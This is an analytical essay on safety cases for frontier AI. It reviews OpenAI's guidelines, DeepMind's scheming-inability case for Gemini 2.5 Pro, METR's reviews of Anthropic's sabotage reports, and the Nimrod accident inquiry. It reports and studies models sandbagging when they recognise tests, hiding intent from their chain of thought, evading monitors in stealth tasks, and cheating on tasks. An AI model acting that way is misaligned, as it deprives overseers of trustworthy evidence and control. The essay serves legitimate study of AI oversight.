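Of these developers, OpenAI asks for the most rebuttal. After the team has written its case, another team member looks for flaws in it and gives an independent assessment of the risk. This is close to a counter-case, and it is more demanding than a box marked "defeaters" because someone other than the author has to raise the objections. If M's developer worked this way, the reviewer would probably ask about deliberate underperformance, and the developer would have to answer.

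The warrant needs the most work. Suppose a team has its model attack the sandbox, the model fails to escape, and the team concludes that the sandbox is secure. If the model recognised the test and held back, its failure is weak evidence for that conclusion. The same model might also behave well in alignment tests because it recognised those. The two layers of protection would then look independent but both depend on the assumption that the model doesn't change its behaviour when it recognises a test. OpenAI wants teams to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and a good safety case would use the results to support an explicit side-claim that this recognition hasn't distorted the evidence. Monitoring could provide a separate check, but its stated goal is to catch *known* types of misalignment.

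The reviewers include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each reviewer can veto the training run. An internal oversight body sees the safety case, and auditors should get enough access to verify it. The dissenter and everyone with a veto work for the company that wants to train the model, which could weaken an otherwise strong safeguard.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines also don't cover deployment inside or outside the company, which is where most earlier AI safety cases began. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which responds to Californian and European law, provides for risk assessments of externally released models and, in some cases, of internally used models that might get around oversight. An external reviewer would want to know whether the two documents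 are linked. For example, if a team had reported during training that M recognised when it was being tested, the deployment case would need to address this before relying on M's scores.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a commentary on OpenAI's decision to withhold a model, thought the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, though perhaps not enough. By November the company was reporting progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the processes it has introduced, and says a model needs a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from there to release. At each stage OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. That is the right question, and a reviewer would need to read the completed cases to see how the teams answer it.

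OpenAI also wants other developers to make such arguments. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports its proposal that companies show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce this. It would base the thresholds partly on how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code. An outside reviewer would have a claim and some grounds but no way to verify the grounds.

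### Two teams, one template

Lee and colleagues expect reusable templates to "reduce subjectivity and promote consistency". They applied theirs to a government system for evaluating tenders, which shows that they can use it themselves. But neither they nor Goemans and colleagues report having two teams independently complete the same template for the same system, and none of the other studies described so far did this.

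Without such a study, we can't tell how much of a safety case comes from the system and how much from the people who wrote the case. After brief training, the MITRE volunteers produced very different templates from the same short article. Professional developers with a more detailed template might agree more, or they might disagree about subtler things. One team might write out M's step from apprentices to beginners as a side-claim while another leaves it implicit in a vaguer one, and both would have filled in the template correctly.

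Comparing safety cases from different companies is risky. If one model's case lists twelve defeaters and a rival model's lists three, the first model may be more dangerous, or its developer may have been more candid. If regulators took longer lists as a bad sign, developers would have a reason to write shorter ones.

A developer could run the study with material it already has. Two teams would each write a safety case using the same model, test results and template, without conferring. The researchers would compare the side-claims and defeaters, then give each case to several outside reviewers who didn't know about the other case. If the reviewers mostly accepted one and rejected the other, the outcome would have depended on who filled in the template.

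## External reviews of frontier AI safety cases

Outside reviewers have begun to examine real arguments from frontier AI developers. The most methodical review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), applies Assurance 2.0 to a case that Google DeepMind published about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. METR used a simpler format but saw far more of the material behind the argument, so comparing the reviews gives some idea of what structure contributes, as distinct from access and expertise.

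### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at DeepMind set out the safety case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). Like the argument about model M, it is an inability argument. They argue that Gemini could not cause severe harm by scheming even if its goals were bad.

The argument depends on two abilities. *Stealth* is the ability to act against the wishes of one's overseers without their noticing. *Situational awareness* is knowing facts about oneself and one's surroundings, such as being a language model that a company is testing, and being able to use them. DeepMind claims that a misaligned model would need both to cause severe harm, with stealth at the level of the best humans and at least basic situational awareness. It then claims that Gemini lacks at least one of them. If H is severe harm, S is expert stealth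 and A is basic situational awareness, the argument is:

H ⊃ (S ∧ A)

¬S ∨ ¬A

Therefore ¬H

Here ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The argument is valid, so a reviewer has to ask whether the two premises are true.

For the first premise, DeepMind cites earlier work on situational awareness and draws an analogy with human employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their employers, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people.

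For the second premise, DeepMind tested Gemini on tasks that stand in for real scheming. Five of the tasks test stealth. In one, the model has to do something subversive and hide the evidence, and in another it has to word forbidden content so that an automatic monitor misses it. Eleven other tasks test situational awareness, mostly by giving the model a task it can't finish unless it realises it must change a configuration file. DeepMind concludes that Gemini does worse than people on the stealth tasks and fails the situational awareness tasks.

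DeepMind also listed doubts about its own argument and released the tests for others to use. Barrett and colleagues call the case more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a frontier model.

### How the reviewers worked

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months. They had backgrounds in safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though for some this was their first safety case. Robin Bloomfield, who co-created Assurance 2.0, is one of the authors. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before the project began and was able to comment on a draft near the end, but had little other contact with the reviewers.

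The reviewers began by studying CAE and Assurance 2.0. Each then read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. Over the next six weeks they divided up the structured work, which included checking the logic, modelling the system, looking for routes to harm, weighing the evidence and building counter-cases. They set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to counter confirmation bias on the developer's side.

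The reviewers held DeepMind's safety case to the standard of a real deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. Some of the criticisms deserve less weight if the case was only research. For example, a missing hazard log is a serious gap in a case for deploying a model, but hardly a fault in a research paper about new tests. The reviewers say the gaps reflect the state of the field and aren't unique to DeepMind.

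### What they found in each part

The reviewers organised their findings by the steps of their own process. Most of the findings also fit Toulmin's parts:

| Part | What DeepMind offered | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned" | No definition of severe harm, the system or the deployment |
| Qualifier | "Almost certainly incapable", but only in the abstract | A stronger claim in the diagram, and no assessment of confidence |
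| Warrant | Severe harm needs expert stealth and basic situational awareness | Counterexamples, and steps with no side-claims |
| Backing | "Expert consensus", and "threat modelling and examples" | Sources that support something weaker, and no threat modelling for the premise about human oversight |
| Grounds | Five stealth tests and eleven situational awareness tests | Weak confirmation that the model lacks the abilities in real use |
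| Rebuttal | A list of doubts | No explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable |

The reviewers found the **claim** unclear. DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so they wrote their own definition, roughly a single incident that causes more than a billion dollars of damage, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether "the model" included the tools, memory and monitoring around it. They drew their own picture of the system with eleven components, and DeepMind's tests covered only one of them, the language model itself.

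The claim is also broader than the argument for it. Most of DeepMind's text is about severe harm *via scheming*, but the claim in the diagram omits "via scheming". Read literally, it would also cover harm from an honest mistake or from a person misusing the model. The reviewers understood that DeepMind deliberately chose the broader wording because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm of any kind, but that assumption needs its own argument.

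The diagram omits the **qualifier** that appears in the text. A board member who looked only at the diagram would read "could not" instead of the abstract's "almost certainly incapable". DeepMind did set a time limit, under which the case covers the model's immediate successors for four months. The reviewers also wanted measurable conditions, because the company would spend those months trying to improve some of the abilities that the case relies on the model lacking. Planning and situational awareness, for example, make a model more useful but also better at scheming.

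The reviewers thought the main **warrant**, that severe harm needs both situational awareness and stealth, was wrong as it stood. A model without situational awareness might learn what it needed from its instructions, stored notes or a leaked password. A model without stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. They therefore recommended that DeepMind show that Gemini lacks *both* abilities.

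They record DeepMind's "or" as a breach of CAE guidance, but it isn't a logical mistake. If severe harm requires both abilities, lacking either one is enough to rule it out. Choosing "or" over "and" makes a large difference to confidence, though. If a board is 80% sure that Gemini lacks each ability and treats the two judgements as independent, it can be 96% sure that Gemini lacks at least one but only 64% sure that it lacks both. The judgements probably aren't independent, because a model that deliberately underperformed could look incapable on both sets of tests.

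The reviewers looked for counterexamples to the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. They cited two incidents, neither of which involved expert stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it released faulty code that sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes.

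The CrowdStrike outage is a good counterexample to the premise as DeepMind wrote it. It is less direct evidence about scheming because it was an accident, but it suggests that a saboteur might need only one bad change that looked like an ordinary mistake. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

The **backing** was thin. DeepMind's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" for the premise about human oversight, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning by analogy. For situational awareness, DeepMind cited two works as evidence of expert consensus, but a reviewer has to read them to see the gaps in their support. One describes a model that schemes by reasoning about its training, which suggests that scheming requires some awareness but doesn't show how much. The other explains why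 awareness matters for deception, but also discusses failures that don't require awareness, such as a model exploiting flaws in how it is rewarded during training.

To judge the **grounds**, two of the reviewers applied the idea behind Bloomfield and Rushby's confirmation measure to the test results. They thought the likelihoods too subjective to publish as numbers, so they gave grades:

| Claim | Strength of confirmation |
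|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| The model does worse on them than people | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model fails those tasks | Moderate |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The evidence is stronger for what happened in the tests than for what Gemini could do once deployed. For example, nine of the eleven awareness tests involve the same discovery about a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model could also fail the tests because it was bad at using tools. The tests mostly ran in a single session, so they couldn't detect awareness that builds up over time.

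The two reviewers valued the exercise because it forced them to look at the evidence from several angles, but they said its outputs were "not directly useful". They were also not entirely consistent about two stealth tests, first describing the results as little evidence either way about stealth and then, in a counter-case, counting them as weak evidence against DeepMind. In one of those tests, models swayed people's decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without detection.

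For **rebuttals**, the reviewers attached defeaters to boxes in the diagram. They list 20 defeaters and mark ten as doubts that DeepMind had already noted, including the small, noisy human baselines and the possibility that the model underperformed on purpose. One of the other ten, about an arbitrary pass mark, resembles DeepMind's own description of its thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary".

DeepMind had already named at least half of the doubts on the list and said that its conclusion would still hold in the near future. Under Assurance 2.0, it would instead have had to resolve each one or justify accepting the risk.

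### Three counter-cases

The reviewers then built three counter-cases. Because the burden of proof is on the developer, each only has to show that DeepMind hasn't justified its conclusion. None of them tries to show that Gemini would cause severe harm.

**The tests can't support the claim.** This counter-case has six arguments, and the reviewers regard any one of them as enough if it is strong enough:

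- The model may have underperformed on purpose.
- The awareness tests cover too little.
- Only two of the five stealth tests provide meaningful support.
- Testing a system from the outside can't provide the assurance that such high stakes require.
- The tests measure what the model does, so they can't distinguish a model that lacks awareness from one that chose not to act on it.
- DeepMind gives no reason to think that behavioural tests alone are sufficient evidence.

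The first and fifth objections overlap, since both depend on a model holding back. The reviewers wouldn't let DeepMind count nine similar tests as nine pieces of evidence, and the same caution applies to counting these as six separate objections.

The fourth objection is the most ambitious. The reviewers say that assurance for systems that could cause severe harm typically requires showing a failure probability of around one in a billion, and that no known method can do this by outside testing alone. If that standard applies, better tests would not make the argument succeed. The objection would then count against any frontier inability case that rests only on behavioural tests, including M's, and DeepMind could fairly ask who chose the standard.

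**Human oversight may not be good enough.** DeepMind doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut the model down. An AI can work faster than any employee and produce more than people can read, and many copies may share the same flaw. Reviewers get tired and come to trust a system that is usually right, and the company has a financial reason to relax its checks. If the model helps write the monitoring software, the oversight isn't independent of the model. DeepMind had raised several of these points itself, and the counter-case combines them into one argument against the premise that human oversight is adequate.

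**Testing the product isn't enough.** The third counter-case covers what the argument mostly leaves out. Someone has to make sure that the tested version is the deployed version, that neither people nor the model have tampered with the tests, that managers will keep up the oversight when it becomes expensive, and that the people doing the work are competent. Feakins and colleagues make a similar criticism, that frontier safety cases ignore how developers build and manage their systems. A reviewer who only attached doubts to boxes already in the argument could easily have missed most of these problems.

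The reviewers drew detailed diagrams for two of the counter-cases but left them out of the paper to save space. They also published no reply from DeepMind. The counter-cases have therefore not been challenged in the way the reviewers challenged DeepMind's case, and some of the objections in them might turn out to be wrong.

### What the structured method added

Barrett and colleagues conclude that Assurance 2.0 enabled them to raise important concerns, but an appendix on their first reading makes it harder to tell how much the method contributed. The six reviewers wrote down their doubts at the start, and the pooled list already contained many of the points they later developed. They could also already see that the case was incomplete. Those with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety assurance found more of the problems immediately.

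At the end of the project they went back to the first list and found four significant points that the structured work had not developed:

- The case considers whether the model *can* scheme, not how likely it is to try.
- It treats the ability to scheme as all or nothing.
- A model needs no stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
- The case mixes an inability argument with a *control* argument, in which people and safeguards stop a model that may be capable of harm.

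The reviewers think they might have developed these with more time. The last is a surprising omission because it concerns the kind of argument DeepMind was making. Dividing the case between people and checking it box by box may have made a problem with the overall argument easier to miss, though the second counter-case comes close to it.

But this isn't a fair test of reading without structure. The reviewers had finished studying CAE and Assurance 2.0 the week before, so they probably already had side-claims and defeaters in mind. The study had no comparison group of equally expert people who had never seen the method, and the paper gives neither the original list of doubts nor a count. The link with experience is the authors' impression of six people. One of the authors co-created the method, so they had reason to want it to look good, but to their credit they reported results that don't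 favour it.

The structured work clearly added detail. The finding that nine of the eleven tests check the same thing is more useful to a developer than the initial doubt that the tests are too narrow. But the reviewers found this by reading the tests, and four person-months of careful reading might have revealed it under any method. The findings that depend most directly on the structure are that side-claims were missing and that DeepMind attached evidence to claims without saying why it supported them.

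The method also had no rule for when to stop. The reviewers found serious gaps in the case's scope very early, and they say that with a closer working relationship they could have rejected the case then and asked DeepMind for the missing information. Kelly recommends much the same thing in his staged procedure. Without that option, the reviewers spent time working out for themselves what DeepMind might have told them.

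### METR's first review of Anthropic

Anthropic has published a series of reports on *sabotage risk*, the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 was very low but not fully negligible. The report is in prose, but it makes explicit claims and addresses nine ways sabotage could happen.

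METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Between August and October 2025, METR read the unredacted report and a draft of an internal review, asked questions in a shared chat channel and held calls with staff. It graded 16 claims on whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly and completely, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed. The first two grades correspond roughly to Toulmin's grounds and warrant, though METR didn't use those terms or draw a diagram.

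METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. Some concerned Opus 4's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Anthropic's argument relied partly on the model being unable to hide its reasoning on complex tasks. But if training had rewarded reasoning that looked harmless, the model might have learned to leave bad intentions out of its chain of thought.

Anthropic first replied that the amount of such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

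This is probably the best example in these reviews of structure helping. The list made Anthropic state an assumption that its conclusion depended on, which is what a side-claim is for. But a reviewer who treated the list as a checklist would have accepted the first answer. The mistake was found because METR knew why the answer mattered and Anthropic was willing to look again and report what it found. METR wanted to check the other answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had done only one such interview by the end of its review.

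An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists 3 and 9. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in its report and answered others in conversation. METR also added some new issues between the two versions, so the counts don't measure the improvement exactly.

METR received a draft of the internal review soon after starting its own, so similar findings would not have been independent. Comparing the two reviews is therefore a weak test of how far reviewers agree about the same argument.

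### The second review, and agreeing with a conclusion despite the argument

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and uses almost the same grading system:

| METR's grades | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims graded | 16 | 15 |
| Claims with a significant issue in the reasoning | 3 | 7 |
| Claims with a significant issue in the information | 3 | 0 |
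| Agree | 14 | 10 |
| Mostly agree | 2 | 4 |
| Uncertain | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic's evidence had apparently become clearer, but its reasoning had become less convincing. The seven issues overlap, because the same doubt applies to four of the affected claims. Anthropic's tests may fail to detect bad goals, especially if the model can tell that it is being tested.

METR had some evidence of its own for this doubt. While measuring what Opus 4.6 could do, it found 19 runs in which the model had cheated, compared with five for the previous model. METR warns that the set-up and the method of detecting cheating differed between the two models. The cheating shows that some bad behaviour had got past Anthropic's tests, although cheating on a software task isn't the same as having dangerous goals.

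METR also questioned a survey that Anthropic had relied on to show that Opus 4.6 was not too capable. According to Anthropic's report, none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that, according to the model's *system card*, which describes Anthropic's tests, three of them had originally said this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR thought they might have felt pressured to.

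METR was "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the tests. But it agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said its confidence rested partly on the fact that the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

METR was therefore relying partly on grounds that Anthropic's argument didn't supply. Two months later, METR (2026) relied on such grounds even more when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the report. It found that the survey results provided little evidence, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

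Toulmin's layout is useful here because it separates a claim from the argument for it. METR accepted the claim about Opus 4.6 but found the developer's argument for it inadequate. A board deciding whether to keep the model in use might care mainly about the acceptance, while a regulator deciding whether to trust the developer's next argument should care more about the inadequacy. METR's grading system in the earlier reviews could hide this difference, because METR called an issue "critical" only if it made METR disagree with the conclusion. An argument that failed to support its conclusion could therefore avoid the worst grade as long as METR had other reasons to believe the conclusion.

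Anthropic revised the sabotage report after seeing METR's draft review, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and recommends the review of the original, since it shows what the reviewers thought of the argument as they first received it. Other developers and reviewers could usefully publish both reviews too, because a reader who sees only the final version can't tell whether the argument was sound from the start or had to be repaired during review.

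### What access and expertise explain

The table compares the three most fully documented reviews.

| Review | What the reviewers saw | Format | Reported effect on the developer's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, April 2026 | Published documents and a brief clarification | Defeaters, evidence grades and counter-cases | None |
| Anthropic, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal material, answers and calls | Assumption list, grades and issues | Revisions, including to what it said about training |
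| Anthropic, March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal review and answers to over two dozen questions | Grades and issues | Revisions that removed eight issues |

The review with the most elaborate structure had the least reported effect, but this is weak evidence about how well the structure works. Anthropic was still revising its reports while METR reviewed them, whereas DeepMind had already published its case when it was reviewed. The reviews also covered different arguments and models, and no one compared formats by giving the same argument to reviewers with the same access.

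It is more informative to look at how the reviewers found particular faults:

| Fault | How the reviewers found it | Would the argument alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind gives no reason why its evidence supports some claims. | They checked the diagram against CAE rules. | Yes |
| "Almost certainly" becomes "could not". | They compared the diagram with the abstract. | Only the lack of a qualifier |
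| Nine of eleven tests are much the same. | They read the tests. | No |
| Five employees changed their survey answers. | METR compared Anthropic's report with the system card. | No |
| Training may have affected the chain of thought. | METR asked, and Anthropic investigated. | No |

Only the last of these needed private information. The tests and the system card were public, but someone had to read them and see why they mattered. The reviewers of both companies also worried that models might recognise tests or hold back in them. They didn't need the same notation to think of this, since the problem is familiar to people who test AI models, and DeepMind had raised it too.

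In the March review, METR withdrew or downgraded several issues after private explanations from Anthropic. For instance, METR had been concerned that training tasks might reward a model for seeking power. It became less concerned after Anthropic described its checks, including a human review of the 4% of tasks that an automatic scan had failed to cover. Public readers can see that METR changed its mind but can't examine all the information that persuaded it.

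Reviewers can also depend on the developer for permission to publish. Anthropic could have vetoed the March review altogether. It still had a veto over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a light review from October based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. The reviewers say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions, and they expected different terms in future.

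Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and shouldn't hold shares in the company. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models and free usage.

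In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed another part of the August report. The review was part of a larger study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, for which METR interviewed staff and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Because the October and November reviews covered different sections of the report, comparing them can't show whether the greater access in November led to this disagreement.

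Greater access also left more for Anthropic to redact. METR was allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had "redacted a lot" from METR's work on the pace of research and accepted that this made the work harder for others to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold them, but outside readers then have to take some of METR's grounds on trust, much as they previously did with Anthropic's.

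## Accident inquiries, practitioners' accounts and the charge of paperwork

Critics of safety cases say that an organisation can fill in every part of one without anyone thinking hard about whether the system is safe. Accident investigators were making this complaint about railways and military aircraft before frontier AI existed, and the best-known example concerns the loss of a British aircraft, Nimrod XV230, in 2006.

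### The loss of Nimrod XV230

XV230 was a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft that had been in service since 1969. On 2 September 2006 it refuelled in the air during a mission over Afghanistan, caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed into a bay beside one of the tanks and touched a very hot air pipe. The bay had no fire suppression system.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry and published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The Nimrod already had a safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote most of it, and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft finished it. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*. In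 the executive summary, reproduced as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot pipe, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the job, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The ministry's team failed to read the company's reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed the work off without reading any of them. The ministry's team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable".

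In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that the sign-off happened during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Nobody at the aircraft's home base had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

The Nimrod safety case only partly fits the charge of paperwork. At the handover it was visibly incomplete, and a reviewer with only a checklist could have stopped it by counting the open hazards. The charge fits better after the ministry's team had rated the hazards. H73 then had a rating like any other hazard, so to find the mistake a reviewer had to ask why anyone would tolerate a fire risk next to a fuel tank.

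### Form, hazard work or incentives

Haddon-Cave thought a widespread assumption had undermined the whole process. People believed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise.

In Toulmin's terms, the flying record is the grounds, and the unstated warrant is that an aircraft with a long safe record will go on being safe. This warrant had plenty of rebuttals. The manufacturer had added more hot ducting in about 1979 and permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989, so part of the record came from a different design. Fuel leaks were so common in the 1970s and 1980s that people got used to them. In November 2004, a few months before the ministry's team finished the safety case, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod.

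Had somebody written the warrant down, a reviewer might have asked what had changed in 30 years. But an explicit argument would have helped with only some of the failures:

| What went wrong | Would an explicit argument have helped? |
|---|---|
| BAE Systems left many hazards open | Only if somebody had read it, since careful readers of the reports could already have found this |
| The ministry's team rated H73 "tolerable" | Probably, if the team had had to give a reason |
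| People assumed that the aircraft was safe | Possibly, because a reviewer could have disputed the assumption |
| QinetiQ signed off reports it had not read | No |
| BAE Systems concealed the amount of unfinished work | No |

The incentives were also bad. Chapter 13 of the Review, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes a ministry preoccupied with reorganising itself and saving money. The logistics organisation that looked after the aircraft had a target of cutting costs by 20% in five years. One former senior officer told the inquiry that people had once needed to be on top of airworthiness to get ahead, but by 2004 they needed to be on top of their budgets. Haddon-Cave judged these pressures "a significant causal factor" in the loss, and said they partly explained, but did not excuse, the failures of the team's leaders.

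In 1998 a review team warned the ministry that the Nimrod force was trying to keep up its old level of activity with far fewer people and fewer serviceable aircraft. The report was dismissed in the notes of a meeting about it as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Both the doubt and the reply were recorded, but the reply did not address the substance. A defeater box would not have prevented that, though a rule against closing a doubt without evidence might have.

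The most direct fault therefore seems to be in the hazard work. Budget pressure and the belief that the aircraft was safe help to explain why nobody corrected it. The form of the argument seems to have mattered considerably less.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. This is plausible, because BAE Systems had already listed the hazard that killed the crew, but it is still a judgement about what would have happened. An inquiry starts from an accident, so it doesn't examine aircraft with equally poor safety cases that never crashed, or aircraft whose safety cases helped engineers find a fatal flaw in time. Haddon-Cave also noted that if the Nimrod's replacement had not been so late, XV230 would probably no longer have been flying.

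He went further in the speech and said that military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they lulled people into a false sense of security. The Nimrod is weak evidence for this, because by his own account the people involved already thought the aircraft was safe. Four years of work on a safety case failed to change their minds, but the inquiry can't show that they would have been more careful without one.

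### Criticism of the format

Haddon-Cave listed a dozen faults in military safety cases generally, most of which concern how organisations produced the cases. Consultants who had perhaps never seen the aircraft wrote them in back offices, at great length, partly to justify their fees. But some of his complaints apply to any structured review. Authors gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors looked at the process instead of the substance.

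Auditing had drawn the same complaint before. After the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former inspector of railways told Lord Cullen's inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave also warned that a GSN diagram whose top goal is that the system is safe can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that very large diagrams are seductive. He had seen some that were yards long. Tim Kelly had similarly warned, in a list of traps that Haddon-Cave recommended to his audience, that people can be "dazzled" by complex coloured diagrams, in GSN or CAE, and that the number of boxes is no guide to the quality of an argument. The intelligence-analysis volunteers in the MITRE experiment may have made a similar mistake when they rated fuller templates as sounder.

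Another of Kelly's traps closely matches the Nimrod safety case. An author draws the goal "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refers the reader to the hazard log. The diagram looks finished, but the log may contain dozens of unresolved hazards, and a reviewer can't discover them by checking the diagram's structure, however carefully.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when people use them properly. He wanted them to be shorter and written in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name. The authority, which the government set up in 2010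 to regulate military flying, now includes the Nimrod's failings and Kelly's traps in its safety case manual, *MASSC Issue 3*.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't, a tendency psychologists call *confirmation bias*. It could also affect reviewers if they read the developer's argument and adopt the developer's way of thinking before forming their own view. She proposes that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

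In her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson also says that safety work often starts too late, aims at compliance instead of building safety in, and treats the system as if it would never change. The Nimrod safety case is an extreme example of a late start, since BAE Systems began it more than 30 years after the aircraft entered service.

Leveson also sees an advantage in rules that prescribe what a developer must do. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, she argued that people who must follow a specific process cannot choose which information to give the regulator, so confirmation bias does not arise.

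That seems too strong. A fixed process removes some choices, such as which tests to report, but somebody still has to decide whether the process suits this system and interpret the results. M's developer could run every prescribed test and then read a low score as proof of harmlessness because it hoped for that result.

Other engineers doubted that safety cases make the bias worse. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, asked in the same discussion why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the American regulator's behalf don't "suffer from it in spades". In a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor reported that some companies present the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to regulators who require safety cases, and that assessors approach both in much the same way. These are experienced people's impressions,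 not measurements, but they raise a fair question about whether any method of certification avoids the bias.

### The defenders' reply

Leveson wrote her main paper on the subject in 2011. The most detailed reply is the *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* by Peter Wilkinson, the offshore safety official quoted earlier on why operators should write their own cases. He accepts that confirmation bias is a real danger and says this is why the British and Australian offshore regimes rely on a regulator to challenge each case rigorously. He thinks she says too little about the regulator and too much about the Nimrod, which he calls a seriously flawed model of a safety case.

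Wilkinson also disputes her statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. He says she gives no source and that published North Sea figures don't support it. But those figures start in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore regime began, so they can't show what happened when operators started writing safety cases. Wilkinson spent ten years at the British offshore regulator, where he helped develop the regime, and later designed the Australian one, so he knows both in detail and has a reason to defend them.

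Another reply is that if a developer has to write down its warrants and the circumstances in which they would fail, other people can challenge them. "The Nimrod has flown for 30 years" is persuasive partly because nobody has to state the rule behind it. Hawkins accepts the criticism of poor practice and says a good safety case must also cover why the system may be unsafe. Hobbs's colleagues started recording such reasons and found problems that earlier safety cases had missed.

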